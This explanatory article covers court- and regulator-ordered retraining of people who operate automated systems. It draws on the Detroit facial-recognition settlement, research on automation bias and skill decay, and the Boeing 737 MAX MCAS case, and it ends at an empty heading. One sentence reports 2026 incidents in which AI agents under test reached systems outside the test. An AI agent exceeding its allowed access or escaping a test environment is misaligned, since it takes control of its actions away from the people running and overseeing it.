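# Mandated retraining of operators of deployed AI systems after safety findings

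## What operators do, and what a retraining order contains

Courts, regulators and employers often order training for the people who work with an automated system after it has done harm. Detroit's police are under one such order. In the lawsuit that led to it, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Robert Williams, who is Black, alleged that the police used facial recognition on a blurry image, mistook him for a shoplifter, wrongly arrested him and held him for thirty hours. The settlement, an exhibit to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), requires the department to teach its officers what the software can and can't establish, and to continue the training for four years.

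Whoever issues an order like this has decided that part of the trouble lay in what the officers didn't know, and that a course can teach it. Sometimes that's plainly right. But an officer may also have known the rule and ignored it, or the software may have presented a guess as fact, and a course doesn't fix either problem. Whether training orders reduce misuse and error depends a good deal on which of these was the cause.

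### The people and the orders

An *operator* is a person who uses, runs or supervises a deployed system and can act on, correct or stop what it does. Examples include an airline pilot flying with automation engaged, the person behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, a detective who requests a facial recognition search, and a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user, who does the task with the system, from the overseer, who watches for trouble and steps in. One person can hold both roles. A radiologist who reads scans with a diagnostic tool is its user, and she is also overseeing it when she overrides a wrong output.

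The framework from Gaube and colleagues helps identify what a course could supply, a question that training orders tend to skip. It sets out five conditions for oversight to work. The relevant information must reach the operator, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. The operator must then have the skill, willingness and authority to act, and a workable intervention must exist. Training can help with noticing, interpreting and the skill needed to act. It can't show a detective a warning that the software never displays, or give a junior employee permission to halt the system. It also does little about a productivity target that rewards people for accepting outputs quickly.

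A *safety finding* is a documented conclusion, by an investigator, regulator, court, auditor or employer, that a system's use caused or could cause harm. A *retraining mandate* is a binding requirement, made after a safety finding, that particular operators take training, once or repeatedly. A *general training duty* is a standing legal requirement to train operators whether or not anything has gone wrong. People writing a retraining mandate can target a particular known failure, while those writing a general duty have to guess at future ones.

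The Detroit settlement fits the definition of a mandate only loosely. It is a compromise that expressly admits no liability, and it doesn't cite the November 2020 internal affairs report that the docket lists among the plaintiff's exhibits. "Retraining" may also be a loose description. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, published by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that helped represent Williams, the city had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had failed to train officers on its dangers. If so, the order mostly supplied *initial training*, which should come before a person first operates a system. *Recurrent training* repeats at set intervals afterwards, partly because of skill decay, the loss of a trained skill that goes unused.

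The main alternative to all of these is a *design change*, which corrects the system, its interface or its permitted uses rather than the operator.

### Misuse, misoperation and overreliance

*Misuse* means using a system for a purpose, or in a way, that its rules forbid. Detroit's policy bars officers from running facial recognition on live video, so an officer who did so would be misusing the software. *Misoperation* means using a system for its proper purpose but handling it incorrectly, which includes trusting it when it is wrong. A detective who submits a permitted still image from a robbery and then treats the match as a positive identification has misoperated the software. A person who misuses a system may already know the rule, in which case discipline or restricted access would probably work better than training. Training is more likely to help with misoperation, at least when ignorance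 caused it.

Research in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often uses "misuse" differently. Many writers follow Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper defined it as overreliance on automation, leading to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 US Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, uses the word the same way. By that definition, a driver who trusts a driver-assistance system too much is misusing it even if he breaks no rule. It's simpler to call this overreliance and treat it as one form of misoperation.

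Parasuraman and Riley use the term *disuse* for the neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause, and designers contribute when they ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault occurs in one case in a thousand, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 5 percent of healthy cases. Over a thousand cases, it will sound about 51 times and be right once, so people stop listening to it. A course that teaches only suspicion could have the same effect, so anyone judging a course needs to count the good outputs that operators reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

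The other term, *abuse*, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse promotes both overreliance and disuse. This complicates a retraining order, because the operator makes the error but the people who bought or built the system may have caused it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what it misses, without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two kinds of error it produces. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong output. One of the paper's cases fits this description, though it involved no AI. People accepted errors from the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence to the contrary, and 736 sub-postmasters were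 wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. The first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, happened in 2016 when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not catch the error.

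A related problem is *complacency*, which means monitoring a system too little when it has usually worked. Weeks before that crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot himself. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote, he admitted that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in messages and calls. He acknowledged in the same sentence that no one should use it that way, so telling him the rule would have told him nothing new.

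### The parts of a mandate

Drafters of a retraining mandate have to settle at least seven things: the finding that triggers it, who must train, what they learn, what standard they must meet, how often they repeat it, what counts as proof, and what happens to those who don't comply. They may choose to leave some of these blank.

The safety finding determines what the retraining covers, so if investigators get the cause wrong, even a well-run course will teach the wrong lesson. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) describes two steps that led to the wrongful arrests. Police fixated on the person the software suggested, then put his picture in a photo lineup for a witness. Detroit's training therefore covers lineups as well as software. If the diagnosis had stopped at the software's bad match, the training would probably have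 left out lineups.

A retraining order also has to specify who gets trained. Training only the person who erred does nothing for colleagues who might make the same mistake, but training for everyone is likely to lack detail. Detroit trains all sworn officers on the policies and gives a more detailed course to investigators in units that use the technology and to their supervisors. Including supervisors seems sensible, since they sign off on detectives' work and can't catch an error they don't know exists.

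Retraining can cover rules, how the system fails, or practice in catching failures. Detroit's investigators must learn, among other things, that poor lighting and face angle reduce accuracy and that studies have found the technology less accurate on darker skin. These are the right facts to know, but the order lists only subjects to cover, with no exercises, and operators who know that a system can be wrong may still miss a particular error. Operators can practice and be tested with *planted errors*, which are cases with a known wrong output, given without warning to see whether operators catch it.

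The weakest standard for completing retraining is attendance. A written quiz tests recall, and a planted error tests performance by showing whether operators notice it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan approved terms that require no test, so an officer can satisfy them without showing that he understood anything. A performance standard would be more informative but harder to administer, because some people will fail and the order must then provide for them, perhaps with more training or loss of access to the system.

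The interval between training sessions matters because skills fade and systems change. Detroit's officers review the policies every year, whereas the detailed course for investigators must be completed within a year by those already in the job, but has no date for a repeat. Even with yearly training, operators could work for eight months with an outdated understanding of how the software fails if the vendor replaces it in March and the course is in November. An order could instead require new training with each major update.

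A retraining order is most easily weakened by what it accepts as proof. An attendance record doesn't show that a person is competent, still less that they behave differently six months later when they have a warrant to write. *Hazard Prevention and Control*, guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, advises employers to check separately whether workers have had the training to understand a safeguard and whether they use it correctly and consistently. Detroit makes access to face searches depend on training, although the training record still shows only completion. Anyone requesting a search must affirm that they have completed the training, and the unit that runs the searches must refuse the request if they don't.

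The penalty can fall on the organization, the operator or both. In Detroit, either side can ask the court to enforce the agreement, and the court can grant costs and other relief. Violating the facial recognition policy is major misconduct, for which the stated remedy is dismissal. People will try to meet whatever requirement the penalty enforces, so a penalty tied only to attendance should produce attendance, but not necessarily learning. Heavy penalties on individuals may also make officers afraid to report near misses that could help improve the course.

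### Where training ranks among remedies

The hierarchy of controls is occupational safety's general guide to when to train people and when to fix the hazard. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* introduces it with the example of a chemical plant worker who gets splashed while taking a sample. The investigators consider training, protective equipment and the sampling station, but not whether the worker needed to take the sample at all.

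The *Hierarchy of Controls* from CDC, the US public health agency, lists five levels in order of general effectiveness and puts that neglected question first. The right-hand column below only illustrates how the levels might apply to police face searches.

| Level | Workplace example | Possible counterpart in face searches |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Stop running the searches |
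| Substitution | Plant-based ink in place of solvent-based ink | Another way of finding suspects, with its own errors |
| Engineering controls | Barriers, ventilation | Software that refuses a poor image |
| Administrative controls | Training, job rotation, limits on access | Training, a second examiner, a supervisor's signature |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | None that is obvious |

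Training is on the fourth of five levels in the hierarchy of controls because the top three control a hazard without much human interaction, while the bottom two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A barrier still works when an employee is tired, whereas training depends on what the employee does.

The usual defense of training is that it can start before a redesign is ready and can address hazards that a redesign would leave. CDC concedes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, and that administrative controls are useful while an employer puts other controls in place. OSHA likewise recommends interim controls while longer-term ones are developed, and a combination of controls where no single method fully protects workers. A police department that buys its software from a vendor can't rewrite it, but it can start teaching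 its detectives. Some hazards will also remain after any redesign short of abandoning the system, and somebody has to know how to handle them. Workers also need training to operate new safeguards. These reasons justify training now, alongside work on the design, but they don't support an order that makes training the whole remedy while nobody works on anything else.

A design change made in software can also be too weak to deserve its high rank. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles over drivers' misuse of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks and eventual suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It included no training, and drivers could ignore some of the new safety features. By CDC's criteria, the best engineering controls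 need minimal user action and prevent users from interfering with them, so the update was a rather weak control. In April 2024 US regulators opened an investigation that covered the update. Written limits on use have a similar weakness. Detroit's settlement forbids an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup. This limit may well matter more than the training, but unless something blocks the warrant, it depends on people obeying it.

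### Evidence from outside AI

The AI systems covered here are facial recognition, self-driving cars, and the chatbots whose invented court cases have led judges to order lawyers into courses. The flight-control automation on the Boeing 737 MAX is not AI, but it is included because investigators examined it more thoroughly than the AI systems, including the part that pilots' training played. Hospital phishing training, which teaches staff to recognize fraudulent emails, doesn't involve operating an automated system, but researchers have tested it as mandated training in a large randomized trial, and the AI cases have no evidence as good.

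A drill that works in a cockpit could be less useful to a detective whose software is wrong in a different way each time. A conventional control program follows fixed rules, so instructors can describe a known fault and rehearse the response to it. Gaube and colleagues point out that people overseeing AI often have to interpret probabilistic signals, which may drift over time or appear only across many cases.

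## How correcting a person differs from correcting a program

Tesla's Autosteer recall changed two million cars with one software update, but the company had no comparable way to correct the people driving them. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came with a written summary that drivers did not have to read. To make sure every driver understood the change, Tesla would have had to teach people who differ in how closely they listen and how much they remember.

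A bad software update is also dangerous because it can reach many systems at once. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) report in *What Lies Beneath?* that after Tesla released a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software in September 2023, one driver's car swerved toward a median at high speed, and several other drivers reported similar trouble. A badly taught course affects operators one class at a time, so someone may notice the problem before the last class.

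The driver in that case took over and avoided a crash. No instructor could have described that swerve in advance, because drivers encountered it only after the new version arrived. The main advantage of a trained person over a patch, which fixes a fault its developers have found, is that a driver who has learned to stay ready can sometimes deal with a fault nobody has found yet.

Software updates are easier to test beforehand than retraining is. Developers can run a new version on thousands of stored cases, fix it, and run the same cases again. An employer can try a course on a small group but can't untrain those people to try a second version, so a fair test needs a comparison group, as in the hospital phishing trial. However, Mohanty and colleagues point out that thorough software testing becomes impractical once people use a system for work its developers didn't plan for.

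### How quickly training fades

People start to lose a trained skill when they stop using it, whereas a software patch stays in place until somebody replaces it. Anyone scheduling a refresher needs to know how fast the skill fades.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) was an early attempt to measure skill loss. It pooled studies in which people were trained, tested, and tested again after a period without practice. About 3,600 search results yielded 52 usable articles. After dropping 11 outliers, the researchers had 178 independent results covering 8,719 people. They expressed each loss as *d*, the later average score minus the earlier one, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1 means the average trainee has dropped to about the 16th percentile of the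 scores at the end of training.

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of *d* = −1.4 after more than a year, which doesn't match the figure in its table, and the table's figure is based on three results. The paper also misreads the statistic when it concludes that after a year the average participant performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level. A *d* of −1.4 means the average person scored below about 92 percent of the scores at the end of training. That could mean losing a small or a large share of the skill, depending on how much the trainees differed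 to begin with.

The losses don't grow steadily either. They look smaller after two months than after one week, probably because each row pools different studies of different tasks. Losses were larger on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and about three times as large on tasks scored on accuracy as on tasks scored on speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Checking a system's output is cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so these results are discouraging for operators. People also did much worse when the later test took place under different conditions from the training (−2.07 against −0.94). Only four results support that comparison, but it is a concern when detectives are taught with slides and must apply the lesson at a search terminal.

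About 88 percent of Arthur and colleagues' results came from laboratory studies, and later work suggests that their figures are too high for some skills. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, keeping only skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.54 standard deviations overall, and by just 0.13 within the first week. Tatel then added newer studies, for 457 sources in all, and found that accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice. Time explained only about 14 percent of the variation in those results, so the average is a poor guide to any one skill.

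*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article, reports the same monthly rates from the same number of sources as Tatel's dissertation, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The article gives the result in a form that employers can use more easily, finding that people lost half of what training had added after about 6.5 months for accuracy and about 13 months for speed. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 111 results and found a smaller average loss, −0.38, with no clear linear relation to time. Skills do fade, but the estimates differ by a factor of two or more, and the most precise ones concern motor skills, so a police department can't use them to decide when its detectives need a refresher on face matches.

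These studies also don't apply neatly to most operators, because operators don't stop working. A pilot may fly every week while the automation does the part she once did herself. To study this, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, into a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

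The pilots still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well, although only two of the sixteen reported ever practicing with all the automation off. They were much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one got through the arrival, the approach and the missed approach (an abandoned landing) without a significant error. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

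The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all sixteen pilots remarked that something was wrong, but twelve still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, including all five who never checked the other altimeters. When every airspeed reading was wrong, fifteen pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of the sixteen had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the others had between four and thirteen. All were active pilots of the same aircraft, yet they differed more than two copies of the same program usually would.

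The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practiced puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training handled the failures no better than the rest. This is the most awkward result for retraining orders. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may have pilots rehearse a few familiar failures without teaching the general skill of working out what is wrong. If so, training loses its supposed advantage over a patch, which is that people can apply it to faults nobody foresaw.

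Sixteen volunteers are a small sample, and the researchers had no earlier scores for them, so the experiment can't show how much any pilot had lost. But the pattern agrees with an older study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch's team trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

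### Watching for a failure that rarely comes

Inattention was part of the trouble in the simulator. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, but only 6.9 percent of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Correlations among sixteen people don't prove that mind-wandering caused the errors, since weaker pilots' minds may simply wander more. But they fit the idea that people lose these skills unless they follow along with the automation.

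Telling people to pay attention does little about this. Suppose a system makes one serious error in a thousand cases and a proper check takes a minute. An operator will spend nearly 17 hours checking for each error. The other 999 checks are unnecessary, and if she skips a few of them, nothing happens. She gradually learns that the system is usually right and concludes that checking is a waste of time, which is false only in rare cases. After a one-day course, she returns to work that reinforces this belief every day.

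Errors become harder for operators to catch as a system improves. If an update cuts the error rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, operators have to do ten times as much checking to find each error, and they get less practice at recognizing one. The update may still be well worth having because there are fewer errors to miss, but nobody should expect operators to catch the same share of those that remain.

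Casner and colleagues propose more frequent practice in diagnosing failures, or more active ways of monitoring, although they question whether people can get better at monitoring automation at all. An employer can also make errors less rare by planting them. If it plants one wrong output in every hundred cases in the example above, operators will see errors about eleven times as often and will find out when they miss one. Planting errors is partly training and partly a change to the job, and it works only while the employer keeps doing it.

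### When an update makes an operator's knowledge wrong

Updates can also make operators' knowledge of a system outdated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor using software that predicts, with 95 percent accuracy, which patients will return to the hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts predictions that she shouldn't.

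To test the idea, the researchers hired online workers to play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the answer computed for them, which earned and cost nothing. Always accepting the advice would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so the way to make money was to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

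Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the AI with one that was right 85 percent of the time. One group of workers got a version that made only some of the old mistakes, such as those on small blue squares, and their scores improved. Another group got a version that made new mistakes, and they did worse than workers would have with the old, less accurate AI.

With such an update, a worker who accepted everything would have gone from breaking even to making a cent per object, whatever kind of mistakes the new version made. The update hurts the people who had learned the old pattern of mistakes. An employer who has carefully trained operators on the faults of one version therefore has more to lose when the vendor changes it.

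A game with colored boxes is very different from hospital work, and nobody could bring any expertise to it. But it probably understates the problem in one respect, because the workers learned the result of every decision immediately and could work out the new pattern during the game. A detective may not learn for months, if ever, that a match was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also propose a way to measure the risk, which they call a compatibility score:

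*C* = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained programs on 200 examples to predict reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, then trained replacements on 5,000 examples. The replacements performed better overall every time, yet their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new program got 60 percent of the old one's correct cases wrong. This is an unusually large increase in training data, so ordinary updates may do better, but overall accuracy wouldn't show whether they had.

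Developers can reduce the damage by adding a penalty during training for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. In these experiments, this could make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. Bansal and colleagues note that a more compatible update would also leave users with less to relearn.

Operators may not realize there is anything to relearn. Mohanty and colleagues had online participants use face recognition software to look for matches to historical portraits. They randomly assigned participants to a Microsoft model from 2017 or one from 2021 on each trial, without telling them which model was running or whether it had changed. They then had ten regular users of a Civil War photo site keep diaries for two weeks while they switched openly between an old model and a new one. The researchers report that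 people had difficulty noticing updates, that the updates affected people's behavior and performance, and that users formed conflicting theories about the models. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) also cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that users often go on trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

This is a reason to retrain operators after a fix as well as after an accident, as regulators did when they paired the 737 MAX's software fix with new pilot training. Operators need to know that the software has changed and where it now goes wrong. The developer can find these new errors by running both versions on the same test cases, and the new course should teach the cases that only the old version got right.

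### Staff turnover, an illustrative example

Even if the software never changes, the people do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an employer's staff miss 20 percent of planted errors before a course and 10 percent just after it. A year later a quarter of them have left, and their untrained replacements miss 20 percent. The other three quarters have lost half of what they gained, so they miss 15 percent. The overall rate is then:

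0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 15% = 16.25%

The course cut the rate by 10 percentage points, but only 3.75 of those points remain after a year. Fading accounts for 3.75 of the lost points and staff turnover for 2.5. With these numbers, turnover would account for more of the loss than fading only if over a third of the staff left each year. The figure of half the gain fading in a year is an assumption, but it seems reasonable because *Procedural skill retention and decay* gives 6.5 to 13 months for the same loss in motor skills.

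Here is what the employer could do about it, assuming that the replacements have only just taken the course and that a refresher restores everything:

| What the employer adds | Replacements miss | Remaining staff miss | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 15% | 16.25% |
| Training at hiring | 10% | 15% | 13.75% |
| A refresher for remaining staff | 20% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

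The last row describes the day after the refresher. If people lose the gain at an even pace, staff who get a yearly refresher will miss an average of 12.5 percent of errors, and staff who get one every six months will miss 11.25 percent. Whether that 1.25-point reduction justifies twice as many courses depends on how much harm a missed error does. The extra courses would probably be justified for an aircraft but not for a spelling checker.

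The benefit of a design change doesn't diminish in this way. If the vendor had halved the number of wrong outputs instead, a new employee would have benefited on the first morning.

### What crews learn from their organization

New staff also learn from the habits and rules already in place, which can undo a training course or take its place. Kahn and colleagues illustrate this with two American air defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without a human decision if their crews allow it, but the two services taught their crews to treat the systems differently.

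Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode. Critics said the training relied on rote drills rather than judgment, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews reason to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people were killed in total. In some of the incidents, the system wasn't in automatic mode, and an operator approved the engagement of a misidentified target. Those operators had been trained, and their training was part of the problem. More of the same drills would presumably have made them approve targets faster.

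The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a target on Aegis, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft may malfunction. But in the best-known Aegis disaster, the crew made the error. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. They had reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly identified it as civilian and climbing.

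This comparison can't show which service had the better approach because it includes no accident rates. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, faulted the Patriot's displays and software as well, so the crews' habits weren't the only cause. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat operators' errors as individual failings that a course can fix one person at a time. If operators have a standing instruction to leave the system in automatic mode, ordering retraining without changing that instruction means asking them to resist their employer.

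### Where a course can't help

Sometimes a person in the right job has the right skills but can't use them. When Casner and colleagues made all the airspeed readings fail together, fifteen of the sixteen pilots checked their other instruments, as good training would have them do. They could still respond to the stall warning, but better checking couldn't have given them the correct airspeed, because no reliable reading was available anywhere in the cockpit.

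AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, can leave people even less opportunity to intervene. In incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside the test. Training the people on duty to pay attention could have helped only if someone was watching while the agents could still be stopped, rather than learning of the incident later from the logs. Training could do more for the people who set up such tests, because they make their decisions before the agent starts. Teaching them to check what an agent can connect to might prevent an incident, but a block on outside connections would offer protection even if they forgot to check.

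## Airline pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators responded twice to a flaw in the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. After a Lion Air crash in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration pointed pilots to a checklist they already had, while the software stayed in service. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346. Regulators then grounded the MAX and let it return only with redesigned software and new pilot training.

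### How MCAS worked

The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation, with no machine learning. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a report by experts from outside the certification team, the MAX's engines differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent.

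MCAS depended on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. When a sensor reported a large angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

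Pilots could reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, which adjust the stabilizer. But if the sensor still reported a large angle, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it permanently, they had to flip two cutout switches. This also disabled the electric trim, so they then had to adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand.

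Flight tests for the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), by the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, confirmed that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, although it needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stability.

Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing asked to remove it from the pilots' operating manual in March 2016, and the FAA agreed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report also finds that one of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was to ensure that pilots wouldn't need simulator training to fly it.

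### The 2018 directive

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin eight days later, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the day after that. Crews were to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer if the stabilizer moved on its own and they noticed any of nine other signs, such as airspeed readings that disagreed. One of the nine signs was an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, it worked on fewer than 20 percent of the aircraft.

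Neither document mentioned MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. When Congress later asked about this, Stephen Dickson, by then the head of the FAA, replied that mentioning a name that wasn't in the pilots' manuals could confuse them in an emergency. The agency wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer rather than troubleshoot MCAS.

That was a reasonable aim, since a crew in trouble has little time for diagnosis, but the approach works only if the fault looks like the one on the checklist. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the cues differed significantly from those of a runaway stabilizer, which slowed diagnosis. She also criticized the FAA for leaving pilots with a poor understanding of how MCAS behaved and for not mandating any training on it.

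The first response required airlines to revise a manual but did not mandate retraining, so no pilot had to practice the procedure or show that they could carry it out. On November 10, after many requests from airlines, Boeing sent them a technical description of MCAS. In January 2019, it proposed Level A training, the lowest level, in which pilots only review written material.

### The FAA's risk estimate

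In December 2018, FAA staff estimated how many fatal crashes would occur if nobody fixed the MCAS software. They assumed that only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. Even with the directive in force, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths during the estimated 30-year lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

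Dickson told the committee that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided on a design change as the permanent remedy and expected Boeing to have it ready by July 2019. Using an instruction as a stopgap is consistent with the hierarchy of controls, but whether it is wise depends on the risk in the meantime. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs, which brought the fleet to 387.

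The FAA's figures implied that this interim risk was small. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft that each fly for 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The two crashes were 132 days apart. In that time 387 aircraft fly about 140 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash was roughly 1.5 percent. This rough calculation spreads the risk evenly over each aircraft's life, and the second crash could have happened even if the estimate was right. But the assumption about pilots was also doubtful.

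With the rest of the estimate unchanged, the predicted number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of pilots who fail. If the FAA had assumed that 10 in 100 fail, it would have predicted more than 150 crashes. If only 1 in 100 fails, two crashes should take about 200 encounters with the fault. Accident investigators described three encounters, two of which ended in crashes. In the third, on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, a different crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. Other crews may have recovered without anyone recording it, but it's hard to believe that nearly 200 did.

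Boeing already had some evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allows pilots four seconds to recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer. This was before Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer in 2016. Boeing noted the test result in at least six internal documents, but told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA. Boeing should have tested more pilots after this result, although one slow response can't establish a failure rate.

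In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the US, also criticized the four-second assumption. According to the committee's report, the board observed that Boeing hadn't accounted for the many other warnings a pilot would face at the same time, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The committee also cites a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation, which concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

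Boeing's second doubtful assumption was that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilot would completely undo each of them. When pilots on the FAA's advisory board tried this in a simulator, they had to keep using the trim switches to control the aircraft, which took considerable attention. That leaves a pilot less attention for working out what is wrong.

### The second crash

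Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Soon after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. According to EASA's summary of what the Ethiopian investigators reported in April 2019, the flight recorder registered four automatic nose-down commands, which the crew countered with the electric trim. The crew then carried out the runaway stabilizer checklist, used the cutout switches and found that the manual wheel wasn't working. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

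By this account, the crew did much or all of what the directive told them to do and still lost control. Part of the problem may have been the checklist. Boeing's data showed that turning the trim wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force. The checklist for stabilizer trim that had stopped working warned that the force could be high and that both pilots might be needed, but the FAA's advisory board found no such warning in the runaway stabilizer checklist. The cutout switches had also changed. On the previous generation of 737s, pilots could disable the automatic trim and still use the electric trim switches, but on the MAX they could not disable one without losing the other.

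Boeing's bulletin mentioned that the electric trim could reverse the nose-down movement, so a defender of the directive could argue that the crew should have reversed all of it before cutting off the trim. But the crew would have had to remember this and do it in the right order while the stick shaker rattled, and the FAA hadn't required them to rehearse it.

On March 12 the FAA said its review provided no basis for grounding the aircraft. EASA suspended MAX flights in Europe the same day, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

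### From a computer course to a simulator

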